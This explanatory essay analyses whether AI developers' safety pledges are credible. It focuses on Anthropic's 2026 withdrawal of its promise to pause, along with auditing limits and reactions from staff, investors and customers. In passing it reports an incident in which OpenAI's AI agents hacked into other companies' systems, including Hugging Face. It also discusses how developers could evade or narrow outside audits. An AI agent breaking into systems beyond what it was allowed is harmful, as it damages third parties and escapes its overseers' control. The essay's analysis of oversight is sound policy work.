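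Trust recovers extremely slowly when outsiders cannot see a developer's conduct. Suppose a visible breach has already reduced an outsider's belief to 12.5%, and the outsider hears only the developer's claims from then on. Each claim multiplies the odds that the developer is committed by 90/86, or about 1.047, and the odds must grow sevenfold for belief to return to 50%. That takes 43 claims (ln 7 ÷ ln(90/86) ≈ 42.8), or almost eleven years at four pledged releases a year. A committed developer would have only about a 1% chance of keeping 43 pledges in a row, so it would almost certainly have to admit another breach during that time.

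The calculation treats a developer's character as fixed, but Patell and Guest warn of a type shift problem, in which decision-makers leave and those who stay can change their aims. After a change of leadership, old breaches and old kept promises should both count for less. The calculation also treats all pledges as equally important, but an opportunistic developer could build trust by keeping a dozen easy pledges and then break the one that matters.

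The assumption that committed developers never lie is also too strong. It implies that one exposed lie should reduce belief to zero, but an honest company can employ someone who lies. Finally, people start from different beliefs, don't know these percentages, and may not revise their opinions as Bayes' rule requires. The example is most useful for the contrast between two kept pledges and 43 claims, which arises because the conduct is hidden, while the developer behaves equally well in both cases.

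### What people give credit for

The evidence on how people judge AI companies' assurances is recent and limited, but consistent. In a 2026 survey experiment on AI audits, researchers gave some of their 3,002 participants information about audits and used a conjoint design, in which people compare profiles whose features vary at random. Participants rewarded firms for being audited, but valued internal audits less than external ones. This is what the theory predicts, since a careless company can praise its own work as easily as a careful one.

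People also seem to respond when a law backs a company's statement. In *Lending Legitimacy to Corporate Digital Responsibility*, Yoganathan, Osburg and Janakiraman (2025) ran four studies using survey data from nine countries, an experiment with Facebook advertisements and a chatbot they built. People who were more concerned about AI more strongly preferred government regulation to self-regulation by firms, and were less willing to share data with the chatbot. When the company signalled that it complied with the EU's AI Act, concern reduced this willingness less, and people felt less vulnerable.

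The message about the AI Act was also a claim that participants could not check. They may have assumed that a company would be more afraid to lie about a legal duty than about its own policy, which is reasonable if regulators enforce the law. Yoganathan and colleagues recommend that firms voluntarily build government rules into their own programmes instead of presenting those programmes purely as self-regulation. But sharing data with a chatbot is very different from relying on a developer to hold back a dangerous model, so the size of any effect on safety pledges is unknown.

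Other surveys cover who should oversee AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) used a conjoint experiment in seven countries and found that citizens generally prefer public governance to private self-regulation. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships, even though they also thought it very important for the United States to dominate AI.

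Many people are also suspicious of the companies' motives. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,690 US adults about regulations the AI industry had proposed. Of those polled, 43% thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought mainly to protect the public, and a third weren't sure. Someone who thinks the proposals mainly benefit the companies would probably discount a voluntary pledge for the same reason.

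People may still judge credibility poorly. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, by Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, found in survey experiments with 2,000 Americans that confidence in an election depended much less on what an audit found than on how it was conducted, unless it found exceptionally large errors. If the same is true of AI, a developer may lose less trust than it expects by publishing a critical audit, but it could also gain trust from a respectable-looking audit that examined very little.

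### The cues, and how a company could fake them

An outsider who can't watch a developer has perhaps six cues to judge it by. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how difficult it is to send a signal successfully without performing the action behind it. Fakeability is one of several considerations in the paper, and it is a good way to compare the cues.

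| Cue | Why it should raise belief | How an insincere developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | People can agree on what would be a breach | Promise precisely what it does already |
| Deadline | Silence after the date becomes evidence | Publish something empty on time |
| Cost | Imitation is expensive | Pay up, if being trusted is worth enough |
| Track record | The developer has had chances to cheat | Keep the cheap pledges and break the expensive one |
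| Outside auditor | Someone else can see the conduct | Limit the auditor's access or choose a lenient one |
| Penalty | Breaking the pledge costs more than keeping it | Set the penalty low or write in exceptions |

Precise wording and a deadline make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a company kept its pledge, though they don't make the company any more sincere. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify both its goal and the evidence that would show the company met it. The evidence matters as much as the goal. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power, for example, had an exact figure but no agreed way to calculate it.

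A company's track record is very good evidence if outsiders could see what it did, but almost no evidence if it consists of the company's own announcements. Spence thought that job applicants need costly signals because they look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers are few and prominent and make pledges repeatedly, so they could in principle rely on reputation instead, if they let outsiders check enough of their promises to earn one.

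A penalty is probably the hardest cue to fake, and the one voluntary pledges nearly always lack. Grossman's work on warranties suggests how a company could supply one. A buyer can't easily verify how well a car was built, but can easily see whether it breaks down, so the manufacturer guarantees against breakdown. If the manufacturer offers less than a full guarantee, buyers should doubt the car's quality. Similarly, a developer whose safeguards outsiders can't assess could promise a large payment to a third party if one of its models escapes a test environment.

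The comparison with warranties is imperfect because Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, while harm from an AI model also depends on the people who use or attack it. A careful developer with many malicious users could pay more than a careless one with few. No company could compensate people for a catastrophe, so a warranty is better suited to smaller failures that give early warning of a large one.

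### What an auditor can verify

An outside auditor could in principle help most, because it can see confidential evidence without passing it on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what auditors of AI developers could do. Several of its authors work for organisations that test AI systems and would gain from more auditing, but they are frank about auditing's present limits. They divide audits into four levels according to how much the auditor must take on trust.

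At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system. The auditor tests several versions of the model through the kind of connection customers use, can switch some safeguards off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the best of current practice. In tests of this kind before release, the British and American government institutes have found faults that developers then fixed.

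At the next level, the auditor spends at least several months examining the company as well as the system. It repeats some of the developer's own tests to see whether they were run as described, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. It also interviews staff, reads records of safety decisions, and sees how the company divides its computing power. An auditor with this access could have reported what share of computing power OpenAI's safety team received, but not what the promise of 20% meant.

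Auditors at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. This is a serious limit because, in the worked example, the opportunists' lies make a claim of compliance nearly worthless. To rule out material deception, Brundage and colleagues would give auditors years of continuous access, a full view of every model, and eventually an understanding of all the company's systems, hardware and governance. They did not consider the two highest levels technically or organisationally feasible in January 2026.

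The value of an auditor's approval depends on the auditor's access. A developer has many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor can be right about the best-known model and miss a riskier one. A finding can also go out of date within days if the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to let evaluators stay inside the company, where they might notice such changes. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually admit outside assessors under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. A reader who doesn't know those terms can't tell whether the auditor behind a clean report found no problems or wasn't allowed to look for them.

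Payment matters for a similar reason. An auditor that depends on the developer's fees may lose the client if it reports a breach, and a developer can look for an auditor that won't report one. The worked example gives a rough idea of how much this could affect credibility. If an auditor exposes half of all false claims, a developer needs only five audited claims, not 43, to climb from 12.5% back above 50%. If people suspect that the auditor keeps quiet about half of the false claims it finds, the developer needs nine. That suspicion would hurt honest auditors and developers too.

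Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that contracts follow standard terms, and that people wait before moving between audit organizations and the companies they audit. They also want a non-profit to supervise auditors under government-approved standards, and other ways of paying for audits. If a government paid, for example, public trust in the audits would depend partly on trust in the government. In Verasight's poll, only 30% of people trusted the US government, though that was about twice the share that trusted Anthropic.

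## What happened when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It announced the change publicly and gave its reasons. Several people who follow the company closely, including some who thought the old promise was unworkable, said they would rely less on its commitments in future. The wider public's reaction is much less clear, because Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon in the same weeks.

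### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

Anthropic based its first policy, published in September 2023, on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if a model was about to need safeguards that the company didn't yet have. It made one narrow exception for the conduct of others. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

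The second version, of October 2024, had a much wider escape clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to act. But the promise still sounded firm in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

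Anthropic had already admitted to some small breaches. An October 2024 entry in its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. It responded partly by extending the time allowed between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it also narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, leaving out all sophisticated insiders. It published these changes with its reasons, though probably few people read them.

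Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a complete rewrite that separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments include maintaining its existing ASL-3 protections, such as filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The most demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

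| | First version, 2023 | Second version, 2024 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause | Pause | No general promise to pause |
| How competitors affect this | Exception for an extreme emergency | Exception if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Delay only if clearly ahead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards |
| Safeguards for future models | Specific controls | Broader standards to meet | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the whole industry |

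Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a model that could double the pace of AI progress, but its safeguards aren't ready, and a competitor with weak safeguards is perhaps two months behind. Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic would have had to pause unless the situation counted as an extreme emergency. Under the second, it could have lowered its requirements, admitted the danger and lobbied for regulation. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead because it has no clear lead and its close competitor isn't careful. It would have to explain the decision publicly. If it relied heavily on the argument that competitors were just as dangerous, it would also need approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

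Anthropic also no longer promises to delay when it is unsure about its competitors. Under the second version, it would pause unless it believed a competitor was being reckless. It now promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that every competitor that is close is being careful. It acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell.

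Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with two kinds of document. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It will also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap that lists its goals. One goal is to find more flaws in its safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bounty programme do. Anthropic says the goals are not "hard commitments", but that it will openly grade its progress towards them.

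### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the pledge was competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. It says this has not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

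The second version of the policy already had an escape clause for reckless competitors, so competition alone doesn't explain why Anthropic needed a new one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first. This is slightly too strong, since Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead. But it can cross first with a narrow lead, and then it can't say that it is only keeping up. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's post defending the change, argues that caution is not a permanent quality of a company, and that a developer stops being cautious when it matches the speed of a reckless competitor.

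If competition is the problem, Anthropic also has good reason to campaign for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought in March 2026 that it was doing less than its own argument required. Anthropic says it still wants such rules, but that American politics has moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some critics reply that the company helped cause this shift, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly dismissed the idea of a pause in his essays.

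Karnofsky (2026) gives a second reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. I find it easiest to understand from the position of the staff who test the models.

Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, seriously hurting the company. Karnofsky says this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

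On 10 February, two weeks before it withdrew the pledge, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a higher one. A critic could say that Anthropic raised the threshold just as a model reached it. In Anthropic's defence, crossing the old threshold would have required it to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own aims, and it published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway.

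This is probably Anthropic's best argument, because the same temptation affects any pledge whose maker decides when it applies. But Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Removing the penalty also removes some of the reason to prepare. Karnofsky replies that embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews will still push staff to meet the Roadmap's goals, though he calls it an open question whether this will work as well. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME he was concerned about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

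Anthropic's third reason is that it could not have met the higher standards alone. Anthropic (2026) cites RAND, an American research organisation, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders see a reasonable chance that models needing protection from state-backed attackers will arrive within two years. He sees no plausible way to provide that protection in time without a pause or something close to one.

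However, some of this was already known. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he writes that even then he thought security that could withstand attacks by states was unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway, hoping companies would work towards it and "figure something out" later. He also says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. In the experiments on presidents, new information removed much of the penalty for backing down, but Anthropic can only partly use that excuse. It does seem to have learned since 2023 how ambiguous its tests are. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but even a large laboratory trial didn't enable it to show that the risk is high.

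### Can a company break a promise it reserved the right to change?

On the wording alone, Anthropic has a good defence. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy. It published the new version on the day it took effect and gave its reasons publicly, as it had agreed in Seoul to do when changing its approach. Karnofsky also doesn't believe the company has yet gone ahead with a high-risk system, so it withdrew the promise to pause before having to act on it.

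Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagrees because of how Anthropic's staff had talked about the policy. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound them to the mast, as Odysseus had himself bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He says they also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers, and dismissed his doubts when he said such protection was unachievable.

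Habryka's main written evidence is an old online exchange. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would actually pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Hubinger now says he was only describing the policy's conditions, not promising that they wouldn't change. Drake Thomas, another employee, agrees that this quotation is a poor example, but concedes that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He includes himself among those who showed poor judgement.

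Habryka compares the policy to a website's privacy rules. A site might promise never to share private messages with third parties but reserve the right to change its rules, then change them a week later and share everyone's messages. The site would have followed its own rules, but its users would rightly feel cheated because they wrote those messages while the promise was in force.

It matters whether anyone relied on the promise. If nobody has acted on a promise, its maker can withdraw it without leaving anyone worse off than if it had never been made. But someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pledge can't get back the years they spent there. People who read a revision clause can expect details to change, but they have much less reason to expect the company to drop the central promise, especially if its own staff are telling them to count on it.

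People disagree about how many relied on the pledge. One commenter wrote that many had based career decisions on it. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made plans because of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who studies AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but disputed the point about regulation because he had expected voluntary commitments to make similar laws more likely.

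Habryka describes another kind of reliance. When people told him that American companies had to beat China to powerful AI, he would answer that China would steal the models. They replied that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. If he remembers accurately, the pledge influenced the strategy of people with no connection to the company. But he is one critic, and nobody has counted such cases.

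The timing strengthens the complaint. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and Thomas says staff had wide access to early discussion of something similar from that January. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic still publicly described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The change was only a proposal until the board approved it, which Mowshowitz reports happened only "very recently". Still, for about a year many insiders knew the company might drop the pledge, while outsiders had no particular reason to expect it.

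Anthropic therefore seems not to have broken the letter of its policy, but it withdrew a promise that its staff had encouraged people to rely on, and gave those people little warning. Whether this counts as "breaking a promise" depends partly on how the phrase is defined. Either way, someone deciding how far to trust the next promise has good reason to consider the encouragement and the lack of warning.

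### What openness was worth

Hardly any of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the pledge at all costs. Habryka thought the old policy was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for being honest, and thinks that officially breaking commitments shows "higher integrity than silently breaking them later", particularly if the alternative is to change the policy just before a release. But he argues that breaking a promise has consequences even when the reasons are good. In his view, the withdrawal makes it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic and for AI companies and governments to coordinate with each other.

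The loss of trust immediately extended to the new policy. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting on its internal models, Habryka objected to the word. Mowshowitz thinks the company should say only that it is "intending" to do things. He has offered to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

He was also reacting to what he saw as a pattern. Many people had believed, partly from conversations with employees, that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalled hearing in 2022 that this was a reason to worry less, and later hearing the same about the scaling policy. For people like him, the withdrawal was a second disappointment, which makes it harder to attribute to bad luck.

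Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably as they studied it. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They then compared the company's three options. It could keep the pledge, pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge but invoke the escape clause when a pause was due, which would tempt it to play down how much its own model added to the risk. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer something in exchange. They preferred the third option, and they valued the new Risk Reports because no other frontier developer explained in a structured way why it was going ahead.

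They were less worried than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. But one reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter, who had believed in the pledge, wrote that they had "given up entirely" on taking Anthropic's statements at face value. The same reader was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which in the reader's view laughed at the idea of safety. If critics generally respond this way, companies have a reason to promise less.

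The withdrawal may also have encouraged other companies to weaken their pledges. Williams and Freund counted eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and feared that some would use its example to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. In July, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. This is consistent with that fear, but doesn't show that Anthropic's decision caused the changes.

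### The public and the Pentagon dispute

All of these reactions come from people who chose to comment, and many of them had criticised Anthropic for years. They are good evidence that some close observers lost trust, but not of how common this was, even among experts. Morning Consult's monthly figures for Anthropic would be the best check on whether the public lost trust.

Even those figures would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic's confrontation with the Pentagon overlapped with the withdrawal and may have improved the company's reputation among some of the same people. The journalist Garrison Lovely condemned the withdrawal but, in the same comment, gave Anthropic credit for "standing up to authoritarianism". Mowshowitz also gave it credit for standing up for its beliefs, and found more hope in a company taking a stand now than in one promising to do so later.

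If the withdrawal lowered trust in Anthropic by four points and the Pentagon dispute raised it by four, a monthly poll would show no change, and readers could wrongly conclude that nobody minded the withdrawal. The dispute could also have lowered trust among supporters of the administration, in which case the withdrawal would look more damaging in the poll than it was.

### Whether Anthropic has kept its new promises

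Anthropic published its first Risk Report and Roadmap along with the new policy. On 2 April it reported meeting two of the Roadmap's goals, by launching its planned research projects on advanced security and by completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These achievements are real but fairly easy, since a company can launch a project that doesn't succeed. Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for them.

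Anthropic has also continued to revise the policy. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, without promising to do so. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This partly addresses Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". The February text required an outside review only if a report both covered an extremely capable model and left out important information. Another revision followed in May, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

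Under the February schedule, the second Risk Report was due by late August 2026. Anthropic's log up to 26 May lists no second report, but none was due yet, so the log can't be used to tell whether the company met its first real deadline. Meeting it would be only modest evidence of good faith, because Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy's text forces the reports to be good. If Anthropic admitted in a report that one of its models posed a serious risk, or that it had missed an important goal, that would be stronger evidence, because an insincere company would be less willing to do so.

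## Do employees, investors, customers and lawmakers penalise a broken pledge?

Employees, investors, customers and lawmakers can all hurt an AI company in ways that most of the public can't. But the best-known protests by AI employees were about secrecy, the danger of the technology or the race between companies, not broken pledges. American lawmakers acted mostly after AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the weeks around the withdrawal of its pledge to pause, so new demand outweighed any loss of customers, though customers can keep buying from a company whose promises they no longer believe.

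### Employees know the most but can say the least

An employee may know months before any outsider that a company has skipped a promised test, but telling anyone can be risky. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell civil society. They did not think all the companies could be relied on to share this information voluntarily.

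The letter also notes that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity. Breaking a voluntary pledge usually isn't illegal, so an employee who reveals a breach may have no protection. Confidentiality agreements add to the risk. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

Hilton and colleagues asked companies to commit to four principles. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with pay or shares already earned. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They would also support open criticism, and would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

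The letter names no broken safety pledge, although it came out only weeks after Fortune reported that OpenAI had not given its safety team the computing power it promised. Its signatories doubted companies' openness but still asked for more voluntary promises, some of which employees can check for themselves. For example, a former employee would know if a company took away her shares.

### More than a thousand signatures

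Far more employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its hacking incident, whose victims included Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development if necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause".

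*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Seventy of them added public comments, and none cited a broken company pledge. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic came closest, writing that AI's risks were too serious to leave to "voluntary industry commitments alone". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had more faith in voluntary action and wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

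Many of the comments were about competition. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that AI companies seemed "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the Hugging Face breach a clear warning that the industry was not prepared.

The statement was hardly a punishment for the companies, because some of their leaders signed it, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to slow AI development, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement also fits Anthropic's argument that a company achieves little by pausing alone. A signatory might have lost faith in her employer's promises, or she might trust her employer completely but worry about its rivals.

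### Resignations

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained about a shortage of computing power. His resignation is the clearest case of one that concerned the subject of a broken pledge. The two best-known resignations from Anthropic in 2026 are much harder to connect to a broken pledge.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February, two weeks before the company withdrew its pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes his complaint that the team faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Many employees already knew that Anthropic was considering a change to the pledge, so Sharma may have had it in mind. But he gave no specifics, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* (2026), and people online speculated about what he meant.

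Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September reached far more people. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

Coxon did not say that he resigned over the withdrawn pledge, although The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentions it in its account of his resignation. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper article that translates his posts at length, does not mention a pledge or a safety policy. Coxon complained that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to win the race themselves.

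Coxon had also been at Anthropic for only four months. He joined after the company had dropped the pledge, and still considered it more cautious than OpenAI at the time. In Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

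His resignation is therefore not evidence that an employee punished a broken pledge. The two are still connected, because he rejected the competitive reasoning Anthropic had used to withdraw the pledge. He thought a private company shouldn't make that gamble on everyone's behalf, and someone could think so without ever having relied on the pledge.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his to keep. That makes his sincerity easier to believe, though it doesn't make his predictions more accurate. Someone exaggerating the danger to make his company look powerful and raise its value, as some people suspect AI researchers of doing, would have waited for the shares. Coxon still had shares in OpenAI, but he criticised it just as publicly.

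Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon, who resigned, but stayed at the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's view that the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. Employees may stay because they think they can do more good inside a company, so staying doesn't show that they trust its promises.

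Public resignations are also a poor measure of how many employees lost trust. People can leave without giving a reason, and resignations don't include people who turned down a job because of a withdrawn pledge. Anthropic could learn more by comparing how many safety researchers accepted its job offers before and after 24 February, and by asking those who refused why.

Employees can organise over a company's principles. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes their concern over the government's treatment of Anthropic, which had refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. However, the letter was about present uses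 of AI rather than a promise to pause, and the signatories did not work for Anthropic, which had just withdrawn such a promise.

### Investors may prefer a company that can't promise to stop

Many employees are investors too. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates about putting its mission ahead of the future share price. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock became worthless, an outcome an ordinary investor would fear. The question suggests that Anthropic still wanted staff who could accept a pause, months after it had dropped its general promise to pause.

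A pledge to pause could cost investors most of their money if the company ever had to keep it. So an investor could trust a company's promises less after it withdraws the pledge and still consider its shares more valuable. Outsiders would then learn very little about trust from a rising valuation, because it would reflect relief or growth unrelated to the pledge.

NDTV reported that Anthropic was in talks that could have valued it at $350 billion when Sharma resigned. That figure provides a baseline from before the withdrawal, but a higher valuation later would not prove that investors had ignored the withdrawal. In a private funding round, the company chooses among willing investors, and those who dislike its conduct can stay out without affecting the price as long as others want the shares. They also have no easy way to bet against a private company. The price therefore mostly reflects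 the opinion of the company's more enthusiastic backers.

Shareholders in listed companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent and Meta can also propose resolutions on AI safety. Where a founder controls the company, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, the overall result can understate support among other shareholders. If a founder holds 60% of the votes and opposes a resolution that gets 24% overall, the resolution has won 60% of the remaining votes (24 out of 40). Even that result would not necessarily concern a broken pledge, because a shareholder may support a safety report to protect the company from lawsuits.

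Investors may become more important once AI developers list their shares, which Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to do (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their main risks, and investors can sue over materially misleading statements. A developer that repeated a safety promise in its disclosures would have more to lose if it didn't mean it. The risk of being sued might also lead developers to promise less, on their lawyers' advice.

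### What Anthropic's revenue shows

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. The company put its revenue run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, at $14 billion on 12 February and at more than $30 billion on 6 April. Any business it lost over the withdrawal was therefore smaller than the new demand.

Anthropic may still have lost customers. If the withdrawal reduced its revenue by 5%, its run rate in April would otherwise have been about $31.6 billion instead of $30 billion (30 ÷ 0.95). A loss of $1.6 billion a year would be a substantial penalty, but nobody could detect it from the published figures, because they don't include what Anthropic would have earned if it had kept its pledge. A developer with more demand than its chips can serve can also replace customers who leave with others who are waiting.

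Revenue also gives more weight to the customers who spend most. A large company buying Claude to write software brings in as much as thousands of individual subscribers, and it mostly needs a capable model and a reliable supplier. Such a customer could welcome the withdrawal of the pledge, since a supplier that has promised to pause might stop improving its product. It would then trust Anthropic more to keep improving Claude, though perhaps less to pause for safety.

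Other events that month could have raised sales. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, an upgraded model for coding and office work, days before Sharma resigned. The Pentagon dispute may also have led more people to subscribe, including some who disliked the broken promise.

Cancellations would be better evidence than total revenue, but only if customers gave their reasons. Someone who cancelled a chatbot subscription in early March 2026 could have been protesting against military contracts, a weakened safety policy or the price. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so a boycott of either company could easily have been unrelated to safety pledges.

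A useful study would compare customers who chose Anthropic partly for its safety policy with similar customers who chose it for other reasons. If both groups renewed at the same rate, the withdrawal probably had little effect on sales. If the first group left more often, customers did penalise the withdrawal, even though total revenue didn't show it.

### Lawmakers and the summer's hacking incidents

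Lawmakers could penalise a company for breaking a pledge more than anyone else could, because they can replace the pledge with a legal duty. But when they act after an incident, it is hard to tell how much a broken pledge contributed to their decision. The experiments on presidents suggest asking whether lawmakers would have reacted similarly if the company had never promised anything. For example, if a company's AI agents hack into another business, lawmakers have reason to worry whatever the company promised.

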